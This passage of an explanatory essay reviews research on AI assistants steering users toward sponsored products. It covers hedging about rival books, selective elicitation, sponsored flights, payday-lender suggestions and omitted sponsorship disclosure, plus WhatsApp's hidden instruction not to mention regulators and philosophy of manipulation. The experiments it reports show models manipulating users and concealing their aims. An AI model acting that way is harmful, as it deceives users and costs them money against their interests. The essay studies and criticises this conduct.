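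| Understated description | "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" | −42 |
| Active hedging | "It has its moments, but it's not for everyone" | −55 |

The other four are to present sponsorship as a sign of quality, compare a book unfavourably with another on the list, make unverifiable claims that readers disliked it, and make provably false claims about it.

Provable lies were rare, so a fact-checker with access to the catalogue would have caught very little. Unverifiable claims about critics and readers were much more common. But some of the most useful techniques for steering need no false claims. Almost any novel is too slow for somebody, and a model can mention this about four books and leave it out for the one it is promoting. It can also write less about the other books; descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

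Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the other books or described them flatly. These two strategies predicted the choice better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their strategies during the conversation and may have described the books differently to a reader who already seemed keen on the sponsored one. The models also praised nearly every sponsored book, so there was too little variation to show what effect praise had.

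When the models had to hide their intentions, they toned most of this down. The gap in hedging shrank from 55 points to 38, and the gap in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. Fewer people chose a sponsored book as a result, but the share was still about twice what chance would produce.

### Why the label did so little

The label and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The researchers also ran the two versions at different times, chat persuasion in January 2026 and the labelled version in February. A label may well help a little, but even a 15-point fall would have left about 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, far more than when the assistant merely put it first.

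One possible reason is that the label marked only the sponsored book, while much of the influence seems to have come from what the model wrote about the other four. A reader who discounts the praise for a labelled book still has no particular reason to doubt a description of a rival as slow. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a point in the book's favour.

Warnings had a similarly limited effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A label may still matter legally, but relying on one to protect users from a persuasive assistant seems unwise.

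Most participants did not notice the persuasion. In the chat persuasion version, only 22.3% reported any bias, though 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Some reports of bias were probably false alarms, since about 11% of people also reported bias in the two placement versions, and in the search version their guesses were hardly better than chance. When the persuasion was concealed, 14.6% reported bias, only slightly more than in the placement versions.

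The 35.1% accuracy in the labelled version is harder to interpret because it may understate how many people knew which books were sponsored. The survey asked whether people had noticed bias, and someone who had read a warning about promoted products might not call the promotion bias. If the figure does understate this, the label's weak effect on choices is more striking.

### A book or a dollar

Before learning the purpose of the experiment, participants could keep their chosen book or take $1 instead. In the chat persuasion version 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% in the search version, and none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. If the sales pitch had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar.

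Persuaded readers therefore seem to have wanted their books about as much as other readers did. But they may not have got the book that suited them best, since someone who would have loved another book on the list never finds out. People were asked before they had read the book, and the descriptions that led them to choose it also told them how much they would enjoy it, so the measure can't show whether the book suited them or was just described persuasively. A better measure of harm would ask people again after they had read the book and, ideally, one they had passed over.

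The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search version, 3.2 in the chat placement version and about 5 in all three persuasion versions. These shares include everyone, and most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the main persuasion version, about one in six of the people who had kept their book (26 of roughly 152) now exchanged it for $1, while five people switched from the dollar to the book.

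This shows that some people no longer stood by their choice once they knew how the assistant had influenced it, which matters if manipulation is wrong in itself, but it doesn't show that they had chosen a bad book. They may have stopped believing the description, or resented the manipulation and given up a book they would have enjoyed. Resentment could explain why the fall was just as large among people who had seen labels from the start, since they already knew which books were sponsored but not that the researchers were studying manipulation.

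### Earlier experiments on steering and spending

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with an older model. In January 2024, 528 people in Britain spent up to ten minutes asking GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then said which they would buy. The researchers had instructed the model to favour one novel subtly and not to lie. *Norwegian Wood* was chosen by 70% of participants when the model favoured it, and by 34% when the model favoured *Kafka on the Shore*. The purchase was hypothetical, and the 36-point gap compares steering towards one novel with steering towards the other, so the effect compared with a neutral assistant must be smaller.

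About 39% of participants did not notice the steering, a much smaller share than in the sponsored-book experiment. Werner and colleagues had told participants that the bot served a seller who preferred some books to others, and they paid a bonus for correct guesses about the bot's aims. People who noticed the steering still tended to choose the book the bot favoured.

One of the transcripts shows how an assistant can use a user's answers for its own purposes. A participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels, but the assistant had to promote *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It conceded that a fantasy reader might prefer *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky. Then it suggested that trying books outside one's usual genres is always exciting and asked whether the participant agreed, a question hardly anyone would answer with no. The participant said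 yes, and the assistant presented this openness as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*.

Assistants may also affect how much people spend. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people a budget of €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a customised version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. In an article for ProMarket, Zac and Gal report that people spent more with the chatbots. The customised version raised spending the most, by just over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget.

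The extra money did not buy items with better Amazon ratings. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, though, and a more expensive T-shirt may last longer without being rated higher. People who used the chatbots reported lower trust than people who used search and found the task harder, so greater trust does not explain why they spent more.

Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending partly to wording and partly to which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. The customised chatbot, which had been instructed to upsell, also argued for spending more. It told one person shopping for a plain black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one might save them money in the long run. That may be true, but the chatbot had no particular evidence about the shirt.

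### Selective elicitation

An assistant can steer users without slanting any description by asking only questions whose answers favour a particular option, a practice called selective elicitation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, both within the shopper's budget. The scores below are out of ten, and "sound quality" stands in for a feature the example doesn't name.

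| | Price | Sound quality | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Pair B | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose the operator earns money when shoppers buy pair B. The most useful question would be whether the shopper cares more about sound, where A is better, or comfort, where B is better. Instead, the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both pairs have the same battery score, so the question raises only the difference that favors B and leaves out sound.

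Now suppose a shopper cares mostly about sound, giving it a weight of 68%, with 22% for comfort and 10% for battery life. Comfort matters more to them than battery life, so they truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant recommends the more comfortable pair, B. Li calculates what each pair is worth to the shopper by multiplying each score by its weight, adding the results, dividing by ten and subtracting a small penalty for the higher price. Pair A comes to 0.760 and pair B to 0.525.

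The answer misleads because it changes the assistant's best guess about the shopper. If the assistant starts by treating every combination of weights as equally likely, a single answer rules out half of them and so changes the average.

| What the assistant knows | Average weights (sound, comfort, battery) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Comfort matters more than battery life | 33%, 50%, 17% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
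| Sound matters more than comfort | 50%, 17%, 33% | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With no information, the two pairs are almost level. The one-sided question puts B well ahead. If the assistant had asked the same shopper about sound and comfort, A would have won easily.

Every sentence in this conversation can be true. The assistant asks an ordinary question, the shopper answers honestly, and the assistant can correctly say, "You told me comfort matters, and this is the more comfortable pair." Nobody could tell from the conversation alone whether anything went wrong, because a shopper who gives comfort a weight of 68% and sound 22% would give the same answer and get the same recommendation. For that shopper, B is the better pair.

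The same could happen with index funds. If a sponsored fund comes from a famous company but charges a high fee, the assistant might ask whether the user would prefer an established company or a monthly newsletter. Most people would choose the established company, and the assistant could then recommend the sponsored fund without mentioning its fee.

Assistants can't ask about everything, and they often skip questions simply to save the user's time. But they have many opportunities for selective elicitation. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, at least 82% of answers with a recommendation also asked the user a clarifying question.

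### A test with simulated shoppers

Li tested selective elicitation in 40 cases with simulated shoppers. Each shopper was a fixed set of weights in a computer program, which answered one question truthfully. A language model wrote the question, and a separate recommender chose a product without data on which one was sponsored.

After a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was the same when the instructions for the model writing the question mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale but told the model to remain helpful. In 39 of those 40 cases, the model still asked about both features that mattered. When it was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%.

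The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the 40 cases, and the recommender chose it in all 16 whether the question was neutral or targeted. The targeted question led to 12 more sponsored choices, all worse for the simulated shopper. The recommender wasn't given the sponsor's identity, so it couldn't have favoured the sponsor deliberately. An operator could therefore truthfully say that its ranking system doesn't use payment information, even if it favours sponsors through the questions whose answers feed that system.

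These percentages don't estimate how real shoppers would behave. Unlike a simulated shopper, a person might interrupt and say, "Comfort, I suppose, but mostly I want good sound," which would defeat the trick. All 40 cases also used the same simple pattern of two products with opposite strengths. The test doesn't show that any company does this. The result for the soft instruction is mildly reassuring.

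In the simulation, a second, neutral question, asked only when the first answer left too much uncertainty, removed nearly all of the loss. An audit of the final recommendations alone could miss this kind of steering completely. A language model that reviewed 20 of the targeted conversations rated every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, but when it checked whether the questions had covered the relevant trade-off, it marked all 20 as failures.

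### Low stakes, explicit instructions and good advice

Choosing an eBook is a minor decision. Most participants in the sponsored-book experiment preferred a dollar to their book, so it was reasonable for them to take a suggestion rather than compare five novels carefully. People may well be harder to steer when they choose a pension.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a choice that is closer to a pension. Investors in the experiment decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. What an investor gets back is proportional to:

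(amount invested each period − charge per purchase) × (1 − final fee)

Someone who invests 45 units each period does better with the first provider, which gives them 39.1 (43 × 0.91), than with the second, which gives them 37.8 (39 × 0.97). Someone who invests 100 does better with the second, by 91.2 to 89.2. The index affects both funds equally, so the better provider stays better whatever the market does. One of the choices is therefore a mistake, unlike with novels, where a persuaded reader can always say that tastes differ.

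Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The share was 87% when a chatbot promoted that provider and 34% when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which identified the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than from poor arithmetic.

Greubel and colleagues also told some investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. This disclosure made no measurable difference, but it did not say which provider the bank favoured, and a more specific one might work better.

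The objection about low stakes is therefore much weaker, but still partly valid. In the two examples above, choosing the wrong provider costs 2% to 3% of the fund's value, and participants earned an average of £4.46 in total. None of these experiments followed people who were investing their own savings and had weeks to ask a relative or another assistant.

Most of the models were also following instructions. Salvi and colleagues told theirs "Do not be afraid to be explicit" and said that participants had consented to deception. The 61.2% figure therefore shows what an operator could achieve by adding a few paragraphs to instructions that users never see. It does not estimate what commercial assistants do today, or how they behave when an operator merely encourages them to favour a sponsor. People also spent more with the ordinary chatbots in the clothing experiment, which had no instruction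 to upsell, so assistants can influence purchases without explicit orders.

The hardest objection to answer is that good advice is persuasive too. The chatbot that led investors into the worse fund also helped many avoid it when given the opposite instruction. People can use the same techniques for aims most of us would approve of. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026), a model explained recommendations for coffee and hotels to 529 people. Plain facts about sustainability left their choices essentially unchanged. When the model framed the same facts persuasively, 69% chose a sustainable option, and when it appealed to what other people do, 67% did.

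Enthusiastic or personal wording is not enough to show that an assistant manipulated anyone, even when it has a large effect. A friend who loves a novel will also call it a masterpiece and explain why you in particular would enjoy it. In the sponsored-book experiment, however, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the model's enthusiasm was unrelated to the books' merits. The model could call the same novel a masterpiece to one reader and "not for everyone" to the next, depending only on whether it was sponsored for that reader. Readers had good reason to treat the praise and the caveats as evidence about the books, and they had no way of knowing that this evidence was worthless.

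## Who gains from the ranking

No publisher had paid for promotion in the sponsored-book experiment, so nobody earned more when a reader chose a sponsored title. Commercial operators often do have something to gain. A travel site may earn commission from some airlines but not others, and a brokerage may earn more from its own fund than from a rival's. Such an operator's ranking can be modelled by giving each option a score:

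score = value to the user + weight × operator's gain

The weight measures how much the operator values a dollar for itself compared with a dollar for the user. If the weight is zero, only the user's interests affect the order.

Suppose a trip is worth $1,000 to a traveller, and two flights have the same times and number of stops. One costs $600 and earns the operator nothing. The other costs $640, and its airline pays the operator $80 for each ticket sold. After paying the fare, the traveller gains $400 from the first flight and $360 from the second.

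| Weight | Score of the $600 flight | Score of the $640 sponsored flight | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 360 | $600 flight |
| 0.25 | 400 | 380 | $600 flight |
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 | Tie |
| 1 | 400 | 440 | $640 flight |

The sponsored flight moves to first place once the weight exceeds 0.5, which is the extra cost to the traveller ($40) divided by the extra gain to the operator ($80). If the sponsored flight cost $900 and paid the same commission, the weight would have to exceed 3.75. A small weight therefore changes the order only when the options are close, and few travellers would notice the change. Each loses only $40, but a site that sold a million tickets this way would cost its customers $40 million.

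A traveller who asked only for help finding a flight still ends up with the more expensive one when the weight is 1, although that weight may sound fair because the operator values its own dollar and the traveller's equally.

An operator can write a weight into its ranking software. A language model may contain no such number but still behave as if it did, because of its training or instructions. A single ranking doesn't reveal the weight. If an assistant wrongly predicts that a traveller prefers the more expensive airline, it will put that flight first even at a weight of zero.

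### Other things an operator may want

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses the term "independent-advice benchmark" for the ranking at a weight of zero, and contrasts it with fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it. The table lists seven of these, with invented examples for a travel assistant.

| Objective | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Sponsored recommendation | Put an airline first because it pays for promotion |
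| Own-offer monetisation | Favour the operator's own package holidays |
| Preference learning | Include an unusual hotel to see whether the user likes it |
| Engagement and retention | Keep suggesting destinations after the user has settled on one |
| Ideological and social influence | Leave out a country for political reasons |
| Welfare and public interest | Put trains above short flights because they pollute less |
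| Platform integrity and safety | Leave out a ticket seller suspected of fraud |

The last three needn't make the operator any money. Leaving out a fraudulent seller is also what an independent adviser would do, so it may not depart from the benchmark. Putting trains first is harder to judge, because it may be good for everyone else but leaves a traveller in a hurry worse off without their agreement.

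The benchmark doesn't always give one correct order. Two honest advisers may disagree about whether a shorter flight is worth another $50, but neither would let a payment from an airline change the order. The benchmark is therefore more useful for deciding what shouldn't affect a ranking than which flight should come first.

Franck and Peitz point out that users and sellers often can't tell whether an option is prominent because it is relevant or because somebody paid. Sales figures don't reveal the reason either. Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not (Owens and Law, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, 2026). Sparky may push expensive products, but it may also remind people of things they need, or people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it.

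### How 23 models treated a sponsor

In an experiment, researchers can control who pays. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models that had a reason to favour a sponsor over the user. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they have good evidence for (quality), give as much information as the listener needs (quantity), be relevant (relevance) and be clear (manner).

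Wu and colleagues derived seven conflicts of interest from these maxims and American advertising rules, under which an undisclosed paid ranking can be deceptive. A model can recommend a more expensive sponsored product, or interrupt a purchase to suggest one. It can embellish the product's description, conceal the sponsorship or hide a flaw. It can also send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself, or promote a service that is likely to harm the user.

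In the main experiment, the model worked for a flight-booking site and had to suggest one of two flights from New York to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, so the sponsored one was on average more than twice as expensive. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of traveller.

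The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsors. One version said to "prioritize displaying" sponsors' flights, and another said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The wording made no significant difference to the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Qwen3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. When Claude reasoned before answering, it almost never recommended the sponsored flight.

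The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to travellers who seemed wealthier. The average rate was 64% for people such as surgeons and lawyers, and 49% for people such as warehouse and fast-food workers. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 65% and 8%. The paper gives other figures for Gemini in places, but all of them show a large gap. Letting models reason first tended to widen the gap, mostly because they then recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier travellers more often.

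The two groups differed in their reasons for travelling as well as their wealth. The wealthier travellers were going to Mumbai for a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the others had a family problem or some other urgent matter. A model might be more careful with someone in trouble, whatever they earn. But wealth seems to matter by itself, since most models also responded to it when Wu and colleagues stated how much money the traveller had.

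A user's wealth is not a reason to recommend the more expensive flight. Paying an extra $700 hurts a surgeon less than a warehouse worker, but neither gets anything for the money.

### Do models respond to the size of the payment?

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models that the site earned 1%, 10% or 20% of a sponsored fare, and that the traveller had between $400 and $200,000. They then fitted a version of the scoring model to the choices, which in simplified form is:

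log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = baseline + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission

The baseline is the model's general tendency to favour a sponsor. A high β means the model avoids the sponsored flight when the extra cost is large for that user, and a high γ means it responds to what the site earns.

Most models responded more strongly and consistently to the user's costs than to the commission. For Gemini 3 Pro, the response to the user's costs (β) was 2.57 and the response to the commission (γ) was 0.01, on a comparable scale. Some models may have had little room to respond to a higher commission because they already chose the sponsored flight nearly every time.

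An operator with a fixed weight would behave differently. With typical fares of $600 and $1,350, a 20% commission earns the site $270, so the sponsored flight comes first if the weight is above 2.8. A 1% commission earns $13.50, so the weight would have to be above 55. A profit-seeking ranking system would therefore treat the two commissions very differently. Many of the models seem instead to have ranked any sponsor higher simply because the instructions mentioned it. If so, a company that paid very little could get almost as much promotion as one that paid a lot.

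When a traveller had enough money only for the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored flight 21% of the time on average.

### Interruptions and omissions

In the second experiment, the traveller had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. The table shows how five models responded. The ranges cover both types of traveller and the different reasoning settings, and the last three columns count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

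| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out its price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–90% | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |
| Qwen3 Next | 31–99% | 53–77% | 0–49% | 61–76% |

The models behaved badly in different ways. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever praised the sponsored flight and always gave its price, but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed it more than half the time but praised the flight nearly every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops in any model's replies.

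Mentioning another flight can be helpful if it is cheaper or faster. These sponsored flights had similar schedules and cost much more, so interrupting to mention them did little to help the traveller. The missing sponsorship disclosures are harder to judge, because the instructions didn't ask for any and a real travel site could put its own label beside the answer. If the site relied on the model to disclose the sponsorship, most travellers would not find out about it.

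The third experiment covered services. When a user asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but some also advertised a sponsored study service. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies and GPT-5.1 in none. When a user was short of money, for example with rent due in a few days, every model except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a sponsored payday lender (a provider of small, very expensive short-term loans) in at least 60% of replies. Claude suggested one in at most 1%.

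In this experiment, the models were instructed to promote sponsors only when they believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. Most either judged a payday loan to be necessary or ignored the condition. An operator therefore can't rely on such a condition to protect its users.

The companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse. The study is still good evidence that similar instructions can produce very different behaviour, so an operator would have to test the model it uses. The results don't show how often real assistants favour sponsors, because the researchers wrote the instructions.

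### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI describes a different arrangement for ChatGPT, in which ads are separate from answers. When it began testing ads in February 2026, OpenAI promised "answer independence", meaning that ads would not influence answers. It also promised to label ads as sponsored and separate them visually from the answer. In its advertising FAQ, OpenAI adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" what the model writes. Ads may appear below a reply, and the company is also testing them during image generation. Plus and Pro subscribers don't see ads.

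The advertising business has grown quickly. Search Engine Roundtable reported in August 2026 that the ads were expanding to 31 European countries. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to Amazon's advertisers in September. Some American businesses can now also link their ads to a "Business Agent", as *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026) reports.

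OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that "product results are not ads". ChatGPT chooses products by their relevance to the request and to anything it remembers about the user. It draws on prices and descriptions from outside providers, what the model generated before searching, and OpenAI's safety rules. It ranks the shops that sell a product by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or main seller.

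The same page warns that a label such as "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value, not that the product is the cheapest. The price a user sees first normally comes from the first shop listed, and another shop may charge less. A user who assumes that the label and price come from a full comparison may therefore be mistaken.

In one version of the page, OpenAI also stated that ChatGPT selects products independently and that they are not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". A later copy lacks that sentence but still includes the statement that the results are not ads. The remaining promise is narrower, since a partnership can influence a ranking without anyone buying an ad. The change doesn't show that partnerships now affect the results.

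Partnerships can also affect rankings for less suspicious reasons. Retailers including Target, Best Buy and Sephora have connected to OpenAI's system for product discovery, and OpenAI says that integrated data from the shopping platform Shopify helps products appear "more accurately and completely". Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT has been taking more of its product picks from sources that supply such data. Up-to-date prices are a good reason to use a source, but a small shop that supplies no data may lose sales even if its product is better.

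### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check whether ads carry a label and appear outside the answer, and count how often ChatGPT names each shop. Researchers could compare the answers on accounts with and without ads, but they would need many repetitions because ChatGPT's product picks vary so much between attempts.

In the example Rijo describes, the new Business Hub showed 690 mentions in ChatGPT and 24 clicks over 28 days, but none of the prompts behind them. A company can therefore see that ChatGPT mentioned it, but not whether users asked for the cheapest product or the best one. Keeping the prompts private protects users and also makes the ranking harder for sellers to study.

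Nobody outside OpenAI can verify what it optimises the answers for. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI's promise that advertisers can't alter answers doesn't fully address this, because OpenAI itself can show more ads if conversations last longer or turn more often to shopping. This seems to fit "advertising inventory generation", another of the objectives that Franck and Peitz list. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way, but separating ads from answers would not prevent it.

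A fee on purchases would give an operator a more direct interest in what people buy. OpenAI has ended one checkout initiative, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). Two days after that report, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, and any fee it earned on Wallet purchases would give it such an interest.

Anthropic's personal finance feature for Claude carries no sponsored recommendations. This removes one motive for steering users, but a company can still gain by favouring its own products or keeping users in the conversation.

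Owens and Law want the law to give AI agents the same fiduciary duties as human agents, such as lawyers and estate agents, rather than rely on promises. An assistant booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that fits the traveller's criteria, even if its operator would earn more from another. In the scoring model, this would set the weight to zero. It would also cover much more than the SEC's abandoned conflict-of-interest proposal, which was limited to investment firms.

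The duty makes sense for an assistant that presents itself as working for the user. Its requirements for a shop's own assistant are less clear, since few people expect Walmart's assistant to send them to a competitor. Owens and Law also anticipate the objection that language models are too opaque for anyone to guarantee their loyalty, and reply that such models should then not be deployed. That seems too hasty, because an operator that may not fully understand its model can still prevent payments from affecting the ranking and leave sponsors out of the model's instructions.

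### Instructions that users don't see

Operators usually give an assistant instructions before the user's first message, and users normally can't read them. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as a request to keep answers short. But an operator can also use them to stop the assistant from mentioning an option.

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, accidentally published hidden notes in the code of its help pages. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes these notes, which never appeared on the screen. Saltman wrote the article for Redact, a privacy software company with a commercial interest in the subject, but it reproduces the text and links to archived copies. Redact read 545 help pages and found 102 hidden passages, most of them harmless, on 80 of the pages.

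One of the exceptions concerned people who couldn't delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and unused ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden text also included the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The chatbot was also not to suggest using another phone with an active number. Yet WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe states that users can complain to a regulator.

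Another passage required the chatbot to avoid any reference to privacy laws when a user mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit, even if the user had brought those laws up. According to the same passage, users should consult a legal professional.

According to Saltman, WhatsApp told WIRED that these were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had exposed them. It said it wanted its chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". By 18 October 2026, the hidden text was no longer on the pages.

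WhatsApp is right to be careful about legal advice, since a chatbot that misstates the law could do real damage, and sending someone to a lawyer is sensible. But telling a user that a regulator accepts complaints is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp already publishes that information. An independent adviser would have mentioned the regulator, because a user who can't delete an account would probably want to know about it, while WhatsApp would presumably prefer fewer complaints.

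No seller paid for anything in this case, so a rule about sponsored options would not have covered it. The passages show only what WhatsApp wanted the chatbot to do, and its actual replies may have differed.

Publishing all such instructions would help outsiders, but Wu and colleagues found that instructions can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. When they told models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, and their rates were often above 90%.

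### The case for paid placement

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it helps pay for the expensive infrastructure behind the free and cheap plans. This is a serious argument, because a subscription excludes people who can't afford one. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

An operator's need for revenue supports selling ads, but not changing the order of the answers. An ad below the reply can raise money without affecting the ranking. To defend a paid ranking, an operator would have to show that separate ads don't raise enough and that steering users is a reasonable way to raise the rest.

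The scoring model can be used to roughly test the second point. In the first example, the traveller pays an extra $40 and the operator receives $80, so each dollar for the operator costs the traveller 50 cents. With Wu and colleagues' typical fares and a 10% commission, the traveller pays an extra $750 and the site receives $135. Each dollar for the site then costs the traveller about $5.60, compared with $1 for each dollar raised through a subscription. Steering people to much more expensive products is therefore a very wasteful way to fund a free service.

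The first example looks better only because the airline pays most of the bill, and it may recover the money through higher fares. It also matters who pays. Most of the models in the main experiment steered wealthier travellers more often, but when the traveller had already chosen a flight, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next, with reasoning on, suggested the sponsored alternative more often to poorer travellers. Steering wealthier travellers might seem a fair way to fund free access for everyone else, but Wu and colleagues argue that anyone who defends ads on those grounds should also count the losses to poorer travellers.

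Paid placement can also inform people. Language models leave many established brands out of their lists, and a new company may have no other way to reach users. A seller with a good product may be more willing to pay for attention because it expects customers to return. The experiments can't test this because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random and made sponsored flights more expensive. Real sponsors might have better products than average, or they might just have higher profit margins.

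Even if sponsors are better than average, users need to know about the payment to judge what it implies about the product, and a label may have little effect once a persuasive assistant has described that product. The argument that sponsorship informs users also doesn't justify a higher position. An assistant that has overlooked a good flight only has to add it to the comparison. An airline could pay to have its fares considered, and the assistant could then rank every flight by how well it suits the traveller. This would be much easier to defend than selling first place, although airlines that couldn't pay might still go unmentioned.

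## What makes an influence manipulative

Most people would object to a travel assistant that secretly sold first place in its answers. If the airline that paid had the best flight, travellers would lose nothing, but many would still feel cheated if they found out. Extra cost therefore can't fully explain the objection. Some philosophers think the secrecy is the problem, while others point to the bad reasons people are given or to the attitude of whoever is influencing them.

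Most accounts of manipulation exclude rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can evaluate, and coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option. But not every other kind of influence is manipulative. A photo of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is neither an argument nor a threat, yet few people would call it manipulative.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by examining what was affecting their choice. The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or a personal one, such as being desperate for money. Lying is one kind of manipulation, since creating a false belief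 is a hidden way to influence a decision.

Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence because it undermines autonomy. We can usually notice what influences us and take it into account when we decide. A hidden influence prevents this, so people who discover one feel "played" even if they got a good deal. Susser and colleagues accept that a larger benefit can sometimes justify manipulation. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels help people reflect, but they call it "plausibly manipulative" for a canteen to put the healthy food at eye level.

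Some manipulation seems to be completely open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also imagines an online marketer who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but the ads still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

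Klenk adds that this definition makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under it, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it. Susser and colleagues would call this a failed attempt, which is fair if the buyer walks away, but does not describe someone who notices the influence and gives in anyway. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, people who noticed that the chatbot was steering them still tended to choose the novel it favoured.

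### Faulty states of mind

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) holds that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Manipulation, on this view, is an attempt to make someone's state of mind fall short of these standards. An assistant that gets a user to focus on a fund company's fame and overlook its fees would be manipulating the user, even if it said nothing false.

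Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), explains why defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason isn't enough. Taken literally, that definition covers only things like hypnosis and misses almost all everyday manipulation. If "bypassing reason" instead means any influence other than argument, then wearing a good suit to a job interview counts as manipulation.

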